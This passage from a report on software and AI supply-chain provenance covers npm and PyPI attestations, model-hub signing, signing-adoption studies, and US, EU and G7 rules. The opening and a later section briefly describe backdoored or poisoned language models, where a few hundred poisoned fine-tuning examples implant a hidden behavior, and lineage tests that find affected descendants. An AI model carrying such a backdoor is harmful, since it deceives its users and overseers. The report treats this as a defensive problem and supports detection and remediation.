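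Some versions on the list may no longer have the backdoor, because later training can weaken it. Once researchers know the trigger, they can test each version directly for the backdoor. The record also identifies the data and settings, so the developer can remove the poisoned documents and retrain the model.

When an audit exposes a flaw in a base model, lineage tests can find some of the affected descendants that lack records. Nikolić and colleagues propose their test for this purpose, so that an organization can withdraw, retrain or protect those models. Their reported matches were most reliable when the tester already knew which parent to look for, as is the case here. But the test missed between a tenth and a fifth of the true descendants, so a company that relied on it alone would leave some affected models running.

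## How much provenance is published, who checks it, and what rules require

A company can use provenance records to find the models derived from a poisoned base model only if the makers of those models published records. A published record protects users only if someone checks it. For the shop's payment server, npm needs a format for build records, the author has to publish one, and the shop's client has to be able to verify it and refuse the package if the check fails. Registries and researchers mostly count how many packages carry a record, and have published almost nothing on how many users refuse a package without one.

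### npm and PyPI

npm has had a format since April 2023. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) told authors who build on GitHub Actions that they could attach a signed record by adding one option to their publishing command. Three years later, few of the busiest packages had one. A programmer's post, *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, took the 50 packages with the most downloads in the week of April 6 to 12, 2026, and asked npm for a SLSA record of each one's latest version. Six packages had a record. Two of the six share a release pipeline, so only five independent publishers were involved.

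Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* gives a much higher figure. After the axios attack of March 2026, Commit, which scores npm packages, checked what it calls the 27 most-downloaded ones and found that about half use trusted publishing. That would be 13 or 14 packages, more than twice as many as the other check found among 50, so the two checks must have used different tests or different lists. Commit ranked packages by raw downloads, which favours small utilities that other packages depend on and leaves out well-known packages such as react and express. Its figure is the better guide for the shop, because the payment server's 200 dependencies are probably mostly such utilities.

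Anyone can verify npm's provenance records with a separate command, npm audit signatures, as the tracking site *Are we attested yet?* explains. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the npm website also checks that the source commit and repository named in a record still exist, and warns visitors if they don't. A person who reads the page before installing can see this warning, but an agent whose startup command fetches the package directly won't. The package manager pnpm can refuse a release that lacks the evidence earlier releases had, but nobody has published how many people turn this setting on.

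Python's registry, PyPI, started later, but adoption grew faster. It introduced attestations in November 2024 (PyPI, 2024), and 17% of uploads in 2025 included one (PyPI, 2025). More than 20% of uploads came through trusted publishing, which authors need before they can attach an attestation, so most uploads that could include one did. Authors seldom had to decide to attach one, because a project that uses trusted publishing with the standard GitHub component produces attestations automatically (Sigstore).

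The 17% is a share of uploads, not projects, so a project that releases daily counts far more than one that releases yearly. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the audit's six packages out of 50.

PyPI also verifies each attestation at upload and rejects any that fails. It adopted this rule after reviewing the PGP signatures that Python authors had uploaded for years, many of which neither PyPI nor users could verify. Hardly anyone checked the signatures, so authors had little reason to notice the problem.

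PyPI still accepts packages with no attestation. pip, Python's standard installer, did not check attestations when PyPI introduced them, so protection depends on what users add. One option is a lock file, which lists the exact packages a project should install. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's standard lock file can record attestation data for each package. If an attacker uploads a release directly, without the project's usual workflow, the change in attestation data shows up when someone updates the lock file. This helps the project only if a person or a program reacts to the change.

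### Tool servers and skills

No one has published a count of MCP servers that have build records. A local server from npm or PyPI can have the same kind of record as any other package there, but these records are probably no more common for MCP servers than for packages in those registries as a whole. A client that connects to a remote server receives no package that a record could describe.

There is also no count of how many skills are signed, although NVIDIA signs the ones it publishes. The common formats have no dedicated place for a signature, so a survey would have to look for any signature files that authors have added.

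### Model hubs

Model hubs are in a good position to change this, because nearly everyone who shares a model uploads it to one of a few hubs. Some hubs are much further along than others.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer model signing. Signed models have a badge on their pages. To verify one, the user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the model-signing program.

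All three downloads in NVIDIA's instructions come from NGC. An intruder who controlled the site could replace the certificate along with the model, so the shop should get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy. Only NVIDIA signs the models, including a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 shown in its illustrations. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a user who wants to know whether they match Meta's release needs evidence from Meta.

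For Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, the evidence is thinner. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) announces that the signing format is integrated into Kaggle, but then describes the work as a prototype and an experiment. It gives no number of signed models. The design itself is worth knowing, because it removes nearly all the work for the author. If the shop's adapter were on such a hub, signing would go like this:

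1. The author uploads the adapter in the usual way.
2. The hub issues an identity token for the author's account.
3. The hub exchanges the token for a short-lived Sigstore certificate, signs the adapter and stores the signature beside it. Sigstore's log records the event.
4. The hub verifies the signature and shows the result on the adapter's page. Users can also download the signature and check it themselves.

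The author no longer has to install or learn anything, but the hub now attests to its own uploads. A thief with the author's password would get a valid signature, and an intruder who could issue tokens inside the hub could sign in anybody's name. An author who checked the log could find a trace of either attack. Signing at upload also does not detect changes made between training and upload. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who presented the Kaggle work, recommends in the same case study that authors sign at training time instead.

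Hugging Face, where the shop found its adapter, is the largest gap. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Authors can put a signature file in their repositories without the site's help, but there is no count of how many do. According to Sigstore, the signing program was still labelled alpha software in October 2025, which may put off cautious companies.

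| | Format exists | Publishers use it | Clients can verify it | Clients refuse what fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm | Since April 2023 | 6 of the 50 most-downloaded packages (April 2026) | Yes, with a separate command | Optional in pnpm; no count of users |
| PyPI | Since November 2024 | 17% of uploads (2025) | Yes | PyPI rejects invalid attestations at upload but accepts packages without one; no count for clients |
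| MCP servers | For local servers, through their package registry | No count | As for the package registry | No count |
| Skills | Signed file lists, as NVIDIA uses | NVIDIA's own; no wider count | Yes, with a separate program | No count |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | Since March 2025 | All models NVIDIA publishes | Yes, with a separate program | No count |
| Kaggle | Prototype (July 2025) | No count | In the prototype, the hub checks and shows the result | No count |
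| Hugging Face | Authors can add signature files themselves | No count | Yes, with a separate program | No count |

### Studies of why people don't sign

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) measured signatures on Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI, Docker Hub (container images) and Hugging Face. Maven Central requires authors to sign, and most of its packages had signatures. On the other three, where signing was optional, signatures were rare.

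The researchers then looked at how signing changed after events such as well-known attacks, new standards and changes in a registry's own rules. The registries' rules made the most difference. News of attacks had little effect, even though signing would have helped against many of them. Requiring signatures increased their number, and good tools increased the share that users could verify. Authors who started signing tended to continue, so most of the difficulty is in getting them to start.

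This was an observational study of existing registries, and Java developers differ from people who share models in more ways than the rules they face. Still, PyPI's later experience suggests the same conclusion, since attestations spread there once the standard tools produced them automatically.

Two interview studies from 2025, both led by Kelechi Kalu of Purdue University, examined signing in companies. For the first, researchers interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners from 13 organizations, who described organizational, human and technical obstacles and disagreed about how much signing matters. The second, *Why Johnny Signs with Sigstore*, draws on interviews with 17 practitioners about signing tools. Those who used Sigstore liked not having to manage keys, but their complaints included difficulty fitting it into existing systems and problems with the public log. These samples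 are too small to show how common each complaint is, and people who agree to discuss signing probably care about it more than most.

Tamanna and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,523 issues from 233 GitHub repositories to find out where SLSA users got stuck. The main difficulties were complicated implementation and unclear communication, and users asked for simpler ways to generate records, better verification and more specific documentation. Because these issues come from people already trying to use SLSA, we can't learn from them why the author of a small payment server never looked at it.

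### Who pays and who benefits

Difficult tools are only part of the explanation. Suppose that users check records at the same rate for every package:

```
protected installations = share of releases with a record
                          × share of users who check it

PyPI, if 5% of users check:  0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085  (less than 1%)
```

The 5% is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real rate. At any low rate, an author who adds a record does work that few users will notice. The author may have to move releases to a supported build service and keep the workflow secure, mostly for the benefit of people they don't know.

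If about 12% of the payment server's 200 dependencies had provenance records, as in the audit of npm's top 50, a client that required records would accept 24 and refuse the other 176, so the server would not install. The shop therefore leaves the check off, which gives authors even less reason to publish records.

People also prefer to leave checking to others, because they benefit even if they never check anything themselves. If one careful company spots a bad release and reports it, the registry removes it and everyone is safer.

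Registries can break this deadlock because they can check a package once for everyone. In 2025 PyPI received about 3.9 million new files and served 2.56 trillion requests, so checking files at upload takes far less work than checking them at every download. Checking at upload also protects people who have never heard of attestations. Each shop still has to specify which publisher it expects a package to come from, because a registry has no way to determine that.

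### The rise and fall of the US attestation form

Governments have tried to change these incentives through law and purchasing. Their rules also use the word "attestation", but in law it can mean a form on which a company declares that it follows certain practices. Such a form doesn't include any file's digest, and software can't check it.

The US government required a form of this kind from companies that sold it software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) covers most of the history. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for agencies. CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency.

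| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| May 2021 | After attackers hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' network software, President Biden issued an order on software security. |
| September 2022 | OMB told agencies to obtain a declaration from each software producer that it followed the government's guidance on secure development. |
| 2023 | OMB clarified that the duty fell on the producer of the finished product. An agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using a product whose producer couldn't sign. |
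| March 2024 | OMB and CISA published a standard form. |
| January 2025 | A second Biden order planned to write the requirement into procurement rules and have CISA check the declarations. |
| June 2025 | President Trump's order removed that plan but left the form in place. |
| January 2026 | OMB cancelled the requirement. |

The January 2025 plan came closest to requiring technical evidence. According to the National Law Review, CISA would have built a programme for companies to upload their declarations and supporting material, which CISA would then audit and verify. The declarations would have been machine-readable, but they would still have described a company's practices, not how it built a particular file. An order dated June 6, 2025, Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), ended the plan.

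In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) then cancelled the two memoranda behind the form. Vought called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may continue using the form and may use contracts to require producers to supply a component list on request.

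For a cloud service, the memorandum advises agencies to ask for a list of what is in the live production environment. This matters for remote tool servers, where the customer can't see which program is running. The operator still writes the list, so a dishonest operator could leave something out.

Mayer Brown expects that contractors will have to follow each agency's requirements separately, since they can no longer rely on a single federal standard (*OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Little has changed for the shop, which never sold software to the government. Neither the form nor its repeal affected what the payment server's author had to publish on npm.

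### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

By contrast, the European Union is phasing in requirements under its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

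From that date, a manufacturer has to assess its product's risks, handle vulnerabilities during a support period, keep technical documentation and sign a declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) notes that the documentation must include a component list. The list has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer needn't publish it. If the payment server depends directly on 12 packages, which bring in the other 188, a list of those 12 could be enough, and a malicious package among the 188 might not appear on it.

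The Act formally requires a company's declaration and documentation. It doesn't require a Sigstore signature, a SLSA record or a reproducible build, though a manufacturer could use these as evidence of good practice.

Lawmakers made special rules for open-source software after developers objected that volunteers would face duties meant for companies. The Act doesn't cover people who share code without making a business of it. A foundation or company that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, but doesn't sell it, is a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. A manufacturer that puts a free component into a product must take due care in choosing it and remains responsible for the product. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which others attest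 to the security of open-source software.

The payment server's author is therefore a manufacturer under the Act if they sell the server, but isn't covered if it is a hobby. The customer-database service probably isn't covered either, because the Act covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to work. It is less clear whether the Act covers skills, because it defines software as computer code. A court might not regard a page of English instructions as code, even though the shop's agent follows it like a program.

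### What the AI Act asks of people who fine-tune

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model is among the most powerful.

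Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the line at one third of the computation that trained the original model. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Suppose that example-lab trained its 8-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens, and the adapter's author used 5,000 conversations of 400 tokens each:

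```
base model:  6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23
threshold:   one third of that           = 2.4 × 10^23
adapter:     6 × 8 billion × 2 million   = 9.6 × 10^16
```

The adapter is about 2.5 million times below the threshold, so its author has no obligations as a provider. A company that does exceed the threshold must document its own changes, including the new training data, but not the whole original model.

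The amount of computation used is a reasonable guide to who can afford paperwork, but it measures danger poorly, because training an adapter on a few hundred poisoned examples can give it a hidden behavior and takes almost no computation. Even above the threshold, the Act requires documentation but doesn't require the fine-tuner to sign the weights or have a training platform sign a record of how they were made.

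### Official advice on component lists and agents

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission to recommend the minimum information that a component list for AI should contain. The recommendation covers seven areas, including models, datasets and infrastructure.

If the shop made a list on this pattern, the part about the adapter might read:

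```
model:         refund adapter
producer:      the adapter's author
digest:        sha256:b7e2...
derived from:  example-lab/base-8b
training data: own help desk, names removed
licence:       Apache 2.0
list author:   the shop, with the shop's signature
```

Whoever writes the list can enter the digest as unknown if they have no access to the model file. As with other component lists, nobody has to prove that the "derived from" entry is true. The signature protects the entry only against later changes.

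The G7 list also has no separate element for skills or tool descriptions, although both can change what an agent does. The working group considered adding an entry for how much a system decides on its own, particularly because of agents, but left it out. The group concedes that a list alone doesn't make a supply chain secure and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis expects it to become a reference point in contracts and purchasing (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies also revised their advice on ordinary component lists, adding each component's digest and a signature by the list's author. They recommend that AI systems meet this general standard too, but state that it creates no new requirements.

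Official work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative with consultations on agent security and on agent identity and authorization (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury says such work isn't binding but often influences procurement standards and what supervisors expect. The identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing login and permission standards apply to agents. NIST has followed up with a series of posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

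Most of this concerns an agent's identity and permissions rather than the origin of its parts. The shop's agent could have a perfectly managed identity and still load a poisoned adapter. A draft that NIST (2026) released on November 9 is closer to the subject. It classifies attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them, and is open for comment until December 18. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it sets no requirements either.

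Advice on MCP is more concrete. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that agents can call new tools while running and that parts of MCP systems trust one another implicitly. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes the center's voluntary guide, which asks for lists of approved servers, signed artifacts and provenance checks.

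| Rule or guidance | Position in December 2026 | Evidence it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal attestation form | Optional for agencies since January 2026 | A company's declaration |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force; most others from December 2027 | A company's declaration, with documentation that includes a component list |
| EU AI Act, for large fine-tunes | In force | Documentation |
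| G7 component list for AI | Voluntary | Documentation, with digests and a signature on the list |
| CISA's 2026 component list | Voluntary | The same |
| NIST's work on agents | Consultations and drafts | Nothing yet |
| Center for Internet Security's MCP guide | Voluntary | Signed artifacts and provenance checks |

The binding rules in this table require no more than declarations and documentation. Only the last entry calls for evidence that the shop's client could check by itself.

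### The case for and against making provenance compulsory

The best evidence for requiring signing comes from Schorlemmer and colleagues, who found that registries' rules changed what authors did, while news of attacks did not. Authors who start signing tend to continue, so a rule may only need to get them to sign their first release. A common rule also addresses the deadlock between authors and users, because a client can safely refuse unsigned packages once nearly every package must be signed.

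Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the industry association SAFECode, says the association's members did not find the American form they had to sign especially burdensome. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidance. Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would produce the necessary evidence anyway. That is fair for large software companies, but such a programme would be new work for small suppliers. Uniform rules can also save companies effort, and Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers now that each agency can decide for itself.

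Vought objected that the form rewarded compliance more than security. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* partly agrees. Sonatype would replace forms with evidence that build systems produce automatically and continuously, but warns that removing paperwork doesn't by itself improve security. The company sells tools for securing software components and would profit from such a change, but it is right to distinguish forms from automated evidence, because a form filled in once can't show that an intruder altered a later build. The form's failure is therefore weak evidence against requiring records that software can verify.

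Compulsory technical records also have problems. People who sign only because they must may sign badly, and useless signatures can accumulate for years if nobody checks them, as Python's old PGP signatures did. A valid signature can also lead people to trust malicious code. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the model-signing format, says the malicious SolarWinds libraries went undetected for months partly because they had a valid signature. It recommends scanning models as well as signing them.

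Making build records compulsory on npm would also burden authors who want to stay independent of large hosting companies. The records have to come from a supported service, in practice GitHub or GitLab, and *Are we attested yet?* has a separate category for packages from platforms that can't produce them. Authors on those platforms would have to move or stop publishing on npm. Volunteers might stop maintaining their packages, which would leave users with old and vulnerable code.

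A requirement would do the least harm, and probably the most good, if it applied to the companies that run registries, model hubs and agent software. It could require them to verify any record an author supplies, reject a release that lacks the record earlier releases had, and confirm that an installed plugin matches its pinned commit. All four companies behind the Plugin4Shell flaw had the resources to add the missing comparison between plugin and commit. Authors who publish no records today would have no new duties. Such a rule wouldn't help with the shop's customer-database server, where there is no file to verify, or with an adapter whose author has never published a signature or a training record.
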